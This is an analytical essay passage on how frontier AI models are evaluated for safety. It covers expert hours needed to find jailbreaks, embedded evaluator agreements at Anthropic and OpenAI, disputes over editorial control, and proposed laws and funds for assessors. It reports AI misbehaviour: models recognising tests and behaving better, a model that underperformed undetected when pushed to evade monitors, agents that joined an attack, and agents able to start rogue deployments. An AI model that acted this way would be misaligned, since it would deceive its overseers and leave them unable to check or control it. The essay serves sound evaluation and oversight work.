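Assessors can also report how much effort it took to break a safeguard. This is a practical version of Schechter's "cost to break", measured in expert hours instead of a market price. When the experts fail, the hours they spent are a lower limit on the time they would have needed to succeed.

AISI has published the best-known figures. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. Systems therefore couldn't be compared by whether they were secure, but the time needed to find a jailbreak varied enormously. Xander Davies (2025) of AISI gave further figures in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the same month. The latest published figure comes from OpenAI, which described AISI's test of GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

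| What AISI's experts tried to break | Expert time needed |
|---|---|
| A leading system's safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| The same kind of safeguards on another system, released six months later | More than 7 hours |
| Biological safeguards, in Davies's comparison of types of request | 5 hours |
| Safeguards against other harmful requests, in the same comparison | 10 minutes |
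| GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking | 6 hours |

The jump from 10 minutes to 7 hours is real progress, but it is partly because the experts only had to find and apply a public jailbreak on the first system, while they had to invent one on the second. An effort figure describes the first successful attack and can quickly go out of date, because the next attacker may need only minutes once somebody publishes the method. The GPT-5.5 test concerned hacking instead of biology, so its figure doesn't show that progress stopped.

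The expert's 7 hours would also cost very little, just $1,400 if she charged $200 an hour. AISI expects a novice to take far longer, but an organised group could hire an expert. Davies adds that models anyone can download were 15 times easier to break than those that companies keep on their own computers.

Testing hours aren't comparable across different people. Participants in Anthropic's first bounty spent an estimated 4,720 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, while AISI's specialists broke another well-defended system in about seven. Automated attacks make human hours even harder to interpret. In February 2026, AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Assessors who use such tools should report how much computing power they used as well as their own time.

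OpenAI made several changes after AISI broke GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards. AISI couldn't check whether the changes worked because the version it received for the final test was misconfigured. OpenAI says the verified serious jailbreaks from other outside testers no longer worked on the released version. This is useful evidence about old attacks, but it doesn't show how long AISI's experts would have needed to find a new one.

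### Four working days

A reward can make an assessor want to search, but she still needs time, access and skill. In 2026 the nonprofit SecureBio, which tests what models know about biology, agreed to assess GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five working days, but it got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work.

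Taylor and colleagues' exercise shows why access matters, since the searchers caught the second sandbagger only after they were allowed to train it. Access can also mean a version of the model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI gave AISI a version of GPT-5.5 that refused fewer requests, so AISI could measure the model's hacking skill without first getting around its refusals.

It takes many attempts to find an attack or a jailbreak that works only occasionally. GPT-5.5 completed one of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. An assessor who made only a few attempts might well have concluded that the model couldn't do it. Giving a model more computing power on each attempt also changes what it can do, and GPT-5.5's results were still improving when it reached AISI's limit. An assessor with little computing power may therefore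 wrongly report that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

The assessor's skill also affects the result. AISI spent two weeks improving the software that connects one model to its hacking tools, and the model then did better on the same tasks. A less experienced assessor would have reported the lower score in good faith.

Even a well-equipped assessor may run tests that don't predict what happens in real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is hard to learn much from test results about settings that weren't tested. A bonus for finding failures on existing tests won't fund the research needed to develop better ones.

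In early 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR agreed that the risk of a resulting catastrophe was very low, though not negligible. But it noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more. If someone else easily finds things that an assessor missed, the assessor's detection probability was probably low, which is also the reasoning behind the two-team estimate. METR also said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. Real use provided evidence that the tests couldn't, but only after the model had been released, and the tests were supposed to inform that decision.

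### When the model recognises the test

A bank can hide a red-team exercise from its staff, but an AI model processes the whole test and may detect that it is being tested. If it then behaves better than it otherwise would, the assessor may find no failures however hard she tries.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so assessors can check it for signs that a model suspects its behaviour is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found clear signs of this in 22.1% of samples from GPT-5.5, compared with 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex. In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 had a reason to score below 50% on purpose. It answered 99.6% of the questions correctly, which looks like honest behaviour. But its reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 52% of the samples where it had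 this reason to fail, and in none of the samples where it had no such reason.

An assessor could discard the trials in which the model showed that it suspected a test. If it did so in 22% of 300 clean trials, 234 would remain, and the 3/*n* bound would rise only from 1% to 1.3%. However, the discarded trials may be the most important ones, because an assessor who wants to find failures will tempt the model as strongly as she can, and an extreme temptation is easier to recognise as a test. A model may also suspect a test without writing so, and those trials would not be discarded.

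The second problem may be getting worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, though this isn't evidence that it does so without instruction. In 2025 AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts for reasoning about deliberate underperformance and found none, though in a few cases a model noticed it was being tested and acted differently. AISI acknowledged that its search might have missed subtler cases.

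Researchers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real work. OpenAI used more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks in a simulation, and flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor. But in Astra's updated system card, OpenAI cautioned that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. In 2026, a researcher writing for Redwood Research was unsure whether the assessments available then could reliably catch a misbehaving frontier model on their own about a year later.

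### What a clean report should disclose

The AEF-1 standard asks evaluators about the conditions they worked under and about their conflicts of interest. For a reader to judge how hard a clean result was to get, the assessor should state:

- which version of the system she tested, with which safeguards switched on, and whether it was the version that customers received;
- what she was looking for, what counted as a failure, and what she left out and why;
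- how many people worked on the assessment, for how many hours, and what similar systems they had broken before;
- what access she had, including any that she asked for and didn't get;
- how many attempts she made, how much computing power she used, and why she stopped;
- which attacks came close to working;
- how many planted flaws she found, if there were any, and how often she raised false alarms;
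- how often the model appeared to recognise the test, and how she checked;
- how she was paid, and what she stood to gain or lose from an adverse report.

Some of these details, particularly the near misses, could help an attacker. An assessor can give those to the developer privately and publish the rest, such as the hours she worked, which are of little use to an attacker. She can also put the main figures in the same sentence as the result. A customer learns much more from "Four specialists found no universal jailbreak in 300 hours, having broken the previous version in 20" than from "We found no universal jailbreak", which could describe a beginner's afternoon of work. The next team can also use the figures as a benchmark.

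## Who pays the evaluators of leading AI companies, and who controls what they publish?

An outside evaluator may need the developer's permission to publish even the basic facts about a test. When METR published a summary of its tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it noted at the top that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post (METR, 2026).

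Within three months, the two leading companies had promised to do better. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to using embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside an AI company with access to its internal systems and staff. According to Reuters, he said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a similar pledge the same day. By December both companies had signed agreements, but the two agreements differ considerably.

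| | Anthropic and METR | Anthropic and Accenture | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator? | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | METR's donors | Anthropic | METR's donors pay for its work; OpenAI supplies computing power to at least two of the others |
| What access? | Close to an employee's | Unsettled when Anthropic announced the partnership | Selected models, records and staff, for a limited time |
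| Who controls publication? | METR, apart from narrow redactions | Anthropic says it may approve reports by new evaluators | The assessors, apart from redactions and some further limits |

### Six desks at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. According to Clubic, a French technology site, six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as the staff who assess its models' risks. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague. The six can't see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or the architecture of the models. Anthropic worries that details of the architecture could leak because METR may also work for its competitors, but it says it will generally try to share them when there is a strong enough reason.

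METR can publish its views on the risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic has no veto and can only insist on redactions in narrow categories that the two agreed in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what the passage said, so Anthropic risks a public complaint if it removes something merely because it is embarrassing.

The six work separately from the rest of METR, including colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but means that very few people outside the company can check the team's reasoning before it publishes.

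Anthropic gives outside evaluators one of three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. An evaluator at the lowest level makes targeted inquiries with whatever access Anthropic chooses to give, and needs Anthropic's consent to publish. An evaluator at the middle level sees more and can publish freely, subject to the same redactions as METR. SecureBio, which had only four working days to assess GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, is at Anthropic's lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and may get wider rights afterwards.

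Anthropic says new partners get less access until it has seen that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources. That is reasonable, but it also means the company being assessed decides which evaluators get more access, so a new evaluator might worry that a harsh first review would hurt its chances.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison isn't perfect. A bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't dismiss them. The two arrangements also differ in the number of people involved. Jacob Krell, a director at the security firm Suzu Labs, told Global Security Mag that six people can't audit a leading AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the agreement the best news he had seen all week. Six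 people with good access will probably find things that sixty outsiders would miss, but even if they reported no problems, most of the company would remain unexamined.

### Paying Accenture

Anthropic had already named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator in September. Faculty is to attack Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended. Anthropic pays for the work. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the "importance and urgency of this work" as its reason, and said that in the long term funding should come from pooled or government sources.

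Accenture has also run a joint business group with Anthropic, under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. If Accenture published a harsh evaluation, it could therefore lose the evaluation contract and also damage a partnership that has nothing to do with safety.

Evaluators had objected to this kind of relationship in an open letter in September. They wrote that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. They also asked for broad access, control over their own findings and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Anthropic's stated requirements for evaluators include financial independence from the company, which is hard to reconcile with paying Accenture directly.

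Accenture is at least large enough to survive losing one client, and its reputation would suffer if it passed a model that later did serious harm. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. But Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluator firms while those firms learn how its models work. If this applies to Faculty, which has more business to lose than the other evaluators, it is also the least free to publish its findings.

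### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the terms at length.

Apollo has the most detailed published terms. Six of its people will spend four months at OpenAI, asking whether the company's models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. They will test four claims:

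- training didn't reward this kind of subversion;
- strong tests and red-teaming don't bring it out;
- models haven't attempted it while OpenAI used them internally;
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Apollo will publish two reports, which will list any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

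A stricter rule covers conversations with staff. Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that. The rule is sensible because a single employee may be mistaken or hold a grudge. But an employee's warning is most valuable when no document records the problem, and Apollo could then publish it only with OpenAI's cooperation.

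METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning training run, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. METR will look for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. The two have also provisionally agreed on an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but haven't settled its scope.

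Transluce has six weeks to check the quality of some of OpenAI's own tests, and it can't publish its findings about models that only OpenAI's staff use. The two plan to follow this with about eight weeks of broader work in early 2027. Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it processes text. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If the report is right, Goodfire gave up a very large sum to stay separate, but readers of its assessments would still want to know that OpenAI had tried to buy it.

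Mowshowitz calls all four good choices and is glad that OpenAI is doing this, but he argues that short pilots don't fulfil Altman's pledge, which he understood as a promise of access like an employee's. The assessors can't see the company's internal Slack messages, face limits on whom they can talk to, and won't check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. OpenAI says it developed its procedures with input from the assessors, to balance deep access against security and confidentiality while keeping the assessments independent.

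All of the reports can be accurate despite these limits. METR can study one training run thoroughly and describe it honestly, but the next run could still have a serious problem. Readers can at least learn from OpenAI's footnote about METR's broader proposal that the assessment is narrower than METR wanted.

### The argument over editorial control

In October, Reuters cited two people familiar with the negotiations who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because the companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. The sources said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, although both had by then publicly promised evaluators independence. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Its agreement with METR came a week later.

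Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

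These replies don't specify who decides what counts as confidential. Some evaluators already work under contracts that can bar them from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, and Reuters saw a contract of this kind. Another person who knew of past dealings said that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, the way a company trained a model could be both a trade secret and the best explanation of why the model misbehaves.

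The investigation of the Hugging Face attack illustrates some of these pressures. OpenAI first offered the researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, two days on site, which grew to six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

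OpenAI redacted non-public information from the researchers' report. The researchers also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They stood by the findings and praised the access they had eventually received. But they also said that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

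That admission matters more than the redactions, because no contract term can remove the pressure it describes. An evaluator with complete control over its text may still soften it so that this company, or another, will give it access in future. The report was still damaging to OpenAI. It revealed that hundreds of the company's agents had joined the attack, so a softer tone evidently didn't hide the main facts.

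### Three dismissals

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports him saying that the company told him verbally it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but not what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.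 He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denies.

OpenAI disputes these accounts, saying that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reports that OpenAI also claimed their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. The company said it agreed with the recommendations the three had made in an open letter, including a continued commitment to working with outside researchers.

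It isn't clear from the public statements which account is right. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, and it may have good reasons not to publish the details. But Balesni says his former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry that someone will search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If staff don't know which conversations are forbidden, the cautious ones will avoid talking to outsiders at all, and evaluators will learn less from them whichever account is true.

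Written rules, like a red team's rules of engagement, would help here. An AI company could tell its employees what they may discuss with an embedded evaluator and promise not to punish anyone who follows those rules.

All three former employees later criticised OpenAI's November agreements, arguing that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. Balesni recalled that during his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asked his colleagues why these conversations were happening at all, given Altman's promise.

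### A critical review that the company could have stopped

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best available evidence on whether critical findings get published. Anthropic argues in these reports that its models are acceptably safe. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) covers Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research.

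Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have had to choose the same answer as one who put it at zero. The survey could therefore have looked reassuring even if all 16 thought the danger was substantial.

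Five of the 16 didn't choose even that answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they had meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR pointed out that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, although it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard. The follow-up also could only lower the apparent risk, because nobody asked employees who might have misread the question and underestimated the model to reconsider.

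One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR raised this with Anthropic and expected the company to correct its report.

METR concluded that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion, and that it would probably have disagreed if it had no other evidence. It agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and because people had used the model for months without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

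The process was still a pilot, and Anthropic had a general veto over publication of this review and the power to redact it, but used neither. METR had secured permission to say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. This made the veto harder to use, because people would have known to ask why if the review had never appeared.

This case is limited evidence because METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion, and we don't know what the company would have done with a review that called the model dangerous. The public may also never learn of reviews that a company suppresses, so the published reviews will make companies look more tolerant of criticism than they are.

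Still, METR has published other unwelcome findings. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside leading companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run outside their developers' control, though they couldn't have made them highly robust. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR says it had more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. METR's *Updates*, a list of its posts, also includes two three-week exercises in which its staff attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. Both exercises turned up new vulnerabilities.

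Both companies continued working with METR nonetheless. Anthropic let METR review two sections of its August risk report and gave it the highest level of access. OpenAI signed a new agreement less than three months after the Hugging Face report, though on narrower terms than METR wanted.

### What does an evaluator gain by finding fault?

METR says in *Featured Research*, which lists its assessments, that it doesn't accept compensation for them. It also takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading ones. It does accept a significant amount of free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its tests.

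METR's money comes from donors. Its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of philanthropists, and its total contributions in 2024 were $13.6 million, according to its tax filing. A pledge can take several years to arrive. In August 2026, METR said it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It needs a lot of money partly to hire staff. Barnes, METR's founder, writes that it has to compete directly with the AI companies for talent.

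This funding protects METR from losing a fee when it reports a problem. But METR, like the driving examiner, earns nothing extra for finding a failure. Its motivation to search hard must come mainly from its staff's convictions and its reputation. A striking and well-supported finding attracts attention, recruits and probably donors.

Donors can also create a bias in the other direction, because those who fund research on losing control of AI may give more when the danger looks greater. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, also say METR isn't truly independent of Anthropic, because it comes from the AI safety movement, to which the company has close ties. A shared outlook could lead both organizations to worry about some dangers and overlook others.

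METR agreed that the risks from Opus 4.6 were very low but called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. That record doesn't fit the simplest suspicions, that METR only wants to alarm its donors or that it wants to please Anthropic. The $71 million also came in before the Hugging Face report appeared, so it can't have been a reward for that report.

METR's main vulnerability is its reliance on access to AI companies. After an adverse report, a company such as OpenAI could shut it out from models, records and staff, without which it couldn't do much of its work. Donors could replace a lost fee, but they couldn't restore that access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood described worries of this kind after the Hugging Face investigation.

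Other evaluators do accept payment. OpenAI described its approach to outside testing in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025). According to a summary by Stan Ventures, the company compensates assessors with money or subsidised computing power and never ties payment to whether the results are positive or negative. This rules out paying for praise, but it also rules out a bonus for confirmed failures. The paid evaluator therefore has no more reason than METR to keep looking for failures, and may also hope for another contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor might ask "Is my business going to dry up?" after an unfavourable report.

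An evaluator that several companies need would be less vulnerable to pressure from any one of them. METR comes closest to this, since a company that refused to work with it would have to explain why its rivals hadn't done the same. A new evaluator with a single client lacks this protection.

### The companies' case

The companies have serious reasons for wanting some control. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, sets them out in a report on outside assessments. Few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and internal teams know their systems far better than outsiders do. There are no agreed technical standards, so two assessors may use different methods and get results that can't be compared. Repeating a company's tests also takes substantial time and computing power.

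The Forum therefore describes developers as deciding when to bring in outside assessors, and how deeply to involve them, based on what is most likely to produce a meaningful result. A limited check of the company's own tests may be enough for a model well short of dangerous abilities, but if a model is near or past a threshold, it may make sense to add assessors who use their own methods, including adversarial attacks. The Forum also lists independent judgement among the qualities of a good assessment.

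Secrecy has a safety purpose as well as a commercial one. The Forum points out that detailed documents about safeguards could help someone get past them. Stolen training methods could help a less careful competitor catch up. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for publicly available models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Companies have also discussed having their own employees watch embedded evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

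These arguments support narrow redactions and careful vetting but not a general veto, because a company can protect a secret by removing the passage that contains it. Anthropic's agreement with METR already works this way, so at least one leading company thinks it can protect its secrets without a general veto.

The case for letting companies choose their evaluators is weaker. Qualified evaluators are scarce, but that mainly means someone competent has to choose them. A large European bank also picks its own red team, but its supervisor can block the choice. The AI companies' agreements are voluntary, and no supervisor has to approve the evaluator, the scope or the date the evaluator has to leave.

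## How could laws and funding reward AI evaluators for finding failures?

The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with their evaluators in 2026 bind only the companies that chose to sign them. A law can bind other companies too, and can set who picks assessors, who pays them and how much. Most of the rules and proposals of 2026 try to keep assessors from being penalized for adverse reports. Few reward assessors for accuracy, and some forbid rewarding them for finding failures.

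### California's licensed assessors

On 9 September 2026, California governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on who may assess AI systems. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, argued that industry can't be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

The other law, Senate Bill 813, requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organisations", assessors that have shown expertise in judging the risks of AI systems. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text. Developers don't have to use these organisations, so a company that expects a poor result can skip the assessment.

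A company that wants an assessment can hire a designated organisation and pay it at market rates. To qualify for designation, the organisation must not accept terms that make any payment, or its amount, depend on the results. This rule stops a developer from paying extra for a favourable report, though the developer can still hire a more lenient assessor the next year. The rule also seems to rule out a bonus for confirmed failures, even one from a neutral fund, because "any payment", read literally, would include it.

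When deciding whether to suspend or remove an organisation, the agency must consider misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, lapses in cybersecurity and conduct that casts doubt on the organisation's competence. Missing a serious flaw isn't on the list, so an assessor who follows the standard and finds nothing faces little risk of either penalty unless her work was visibly bad.

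Developers do have one reason to buy an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* calls the phrase unclear but suggests courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. A developer would then want an audit for much the same reason an online shop wants a scan, to have a document to show somebody else. Because the clause refers to the audit having taken place and not to what it found, it gives the developer no reason to prefer a thorough auditor to a quick one.

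Bauer-Kahan's law, Assembly Bill 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors can't take on an audit if a financial or business interest would impair their objectivity, or negotiate for employment with a company while auditing it. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and a violation can lead to removal from the register and referral to the state's Attorney General.

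Audit firms also may not retaliate against employees for certain kinds of whistleblowing. This protects a junior auditor whose own firm wants to soften her findings, a situation the rules on conflicts of interest don't cover. The report goes to the audited company and, according to Mondaq, must include remedies for any deficiencies, but SB 813 doesn't require the developer to act on an adverse finding.

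Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the agency to move faster. It must publish its criteria for designation by May 2027 and open the register that year. He also asked for advice on placing designated organisations inside leading AI companies, which currently choose their own evaluators.

The laws had interested parties on both sides. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), which deals with an earlier draft, names Fathom as the bill's source. Fathom also ran a poll in which 67% of Americans viewed such organisations positively. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills, fearing a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported them, but this committed it to little because neither law requires it to buy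 an audit.

### Compulsory assessment

Other legislators want to require the largest developers to be assessed. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys the American laws and bills.

| Rule | Status in autumn 2026 | Who must undergo assessment | Who approves the assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law | Nobody | State operations agency |
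| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law | Nobody (a pilot with up to five assessors) | State consumer protection department |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | No body named |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Developers of frontier models, twice a year | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in Congress | Very large frontier developers, twice a year | Department of Commerce |

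When audits are mandatory, a developer can't avoid bad news by refusing to look for it. But audits were also mandatory for the factories in Gujarat, and auditors still misreported the pollution while the factories chose and paid them. Illinois requires auditors to be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers. An auditor who owns no shares in a developer is financially independent in one sense, but she may still hope for next year's contract. The survey mentions no rule in these laws or bills that stops developers from choosing their assessors, or that rewards assessors for what they find.

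The discussion draft in Congress would protect assessors from lawsuits unless they committed wilful misconduct. An assessor could then report a serious flaw without fear that the developer would sue. But the same immunity would cover an assessor who carelessly missed the flaw, and fear of liability is one of the few things that make an assessor on a flat fee search hard. Limiting the immunity to reported findings would protect assessors who report flaws while leaving them liable for careless searches.

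These rules also differ in what follows an adverse finding. Anthropic has offered Congress a draft bill under which, according to Kalkar and colleagues, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Most serious flaws would fall below that threshold, and the developer could decide whether to repair them. But a high threshold also gives developers less reason to hide ordinary findings, since they know these won't lead the government to act. European banks also have less reason to hide problems, because they get the same attestation however badly a test goes.

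In Europe, companies can sign a code of practice for general-purpose AI that sets out when a model needs an independent assessment (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). The code guarantees outside assessors some work, but it doesn't by itself change what they gain from finding a failure.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the least demanding measure. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary document covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force, so nobody can compel a signatory to act on an audit that finds failures. Kalkar and colleagues regard it as an endorsement of self-regulation, in which companies choose and pay their own evaluators. The board committee could help if the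 auditor reports directly to it rather than to the managers whose work the auditor is criticising.

### Taking the choice away from the developer

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its investment in developing general-purpose AI, roughly $10 million to $50 million in mid-2025. A nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and would move assessors to a different company after a set period. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

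This would remove most of the penalty for an adverse report, because no single company could take away the assessor's next job. But the companies would contribute voluntarily, so several of them could stop if they disliked the fund's findings, and the assessors would know this. Tlaie was a fellow at SaferAI, which works on measuring AI risks and might qualify for money from the fund.

Kalkar and colleagues want a compulsory levy instead. They base it partly on the fees that American drug companies have paid since 1992 to fund the regulator's review of their trials. They contrast the levy with the funding of the board that hears appeals against Meta's decisions to remove posts. Meta paid $130 million into an irrevocable trust that funds the board and holds its members' contracts, but the board still depends on Meta to add more money.

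Their scheme separates several jobs:

- A designation body decides who is qualified to assess which kinds of system, and reviews the quality of their work.
- A separately governed administrator collects the levy and pays the assessors. Neither developers nor assessors have any role in running it.
- A committee whose members serve fixed terms assigns each assessment. Assessors bid by submitting a plan, and the committee compares prices only among plans that are technically good enough.
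- An arbitrator settles disputes over what the developer must show the assessor.

A developer could object to an assessor who had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but couldn't pick a replacement. The fund would also set aside money to repeat tests, and neither the developers nor the original assessor could veto a repeat.

Assessors would earn their fees in stages, for example when they deliver their evidence and then their final report. Kalkar and colleagues rule out extra pay for a favourable result or for "discovering more failures". They want evaluators who have no preferred finding, and point out that forensic scientists have had to guard against bias even among well-meaning experts.

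Under their scheme, the fund pays an assessor if she is certified and has followed her approved plan, which gives her little reason to investigate an odd result that her plan didn't cover. They propose two measures that partly address this. The designation body would re-examine some assessments, chosen partly at random, and assessors whose work was reviewed well would get more of it. A separate certification body would test assessors' skills and could slip simulated cases into their ordinary workload, much as airport inspectors are shown images of fake bombs on their screens. Both measures reward accuracy, provided that the reviewers can distinguish a thorough search from one that only looks orderly.

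Kalkar and Chowdhury work for Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company that could earn money from such a fund. They also argue for assessing everyday uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, as well as catastrophic risks. Their argument has merit because a scheme limited to catastrophic risks would pay nobody to discover that a hiring tool discriminates, but the broader scope would also enlarge the market for their company's services.

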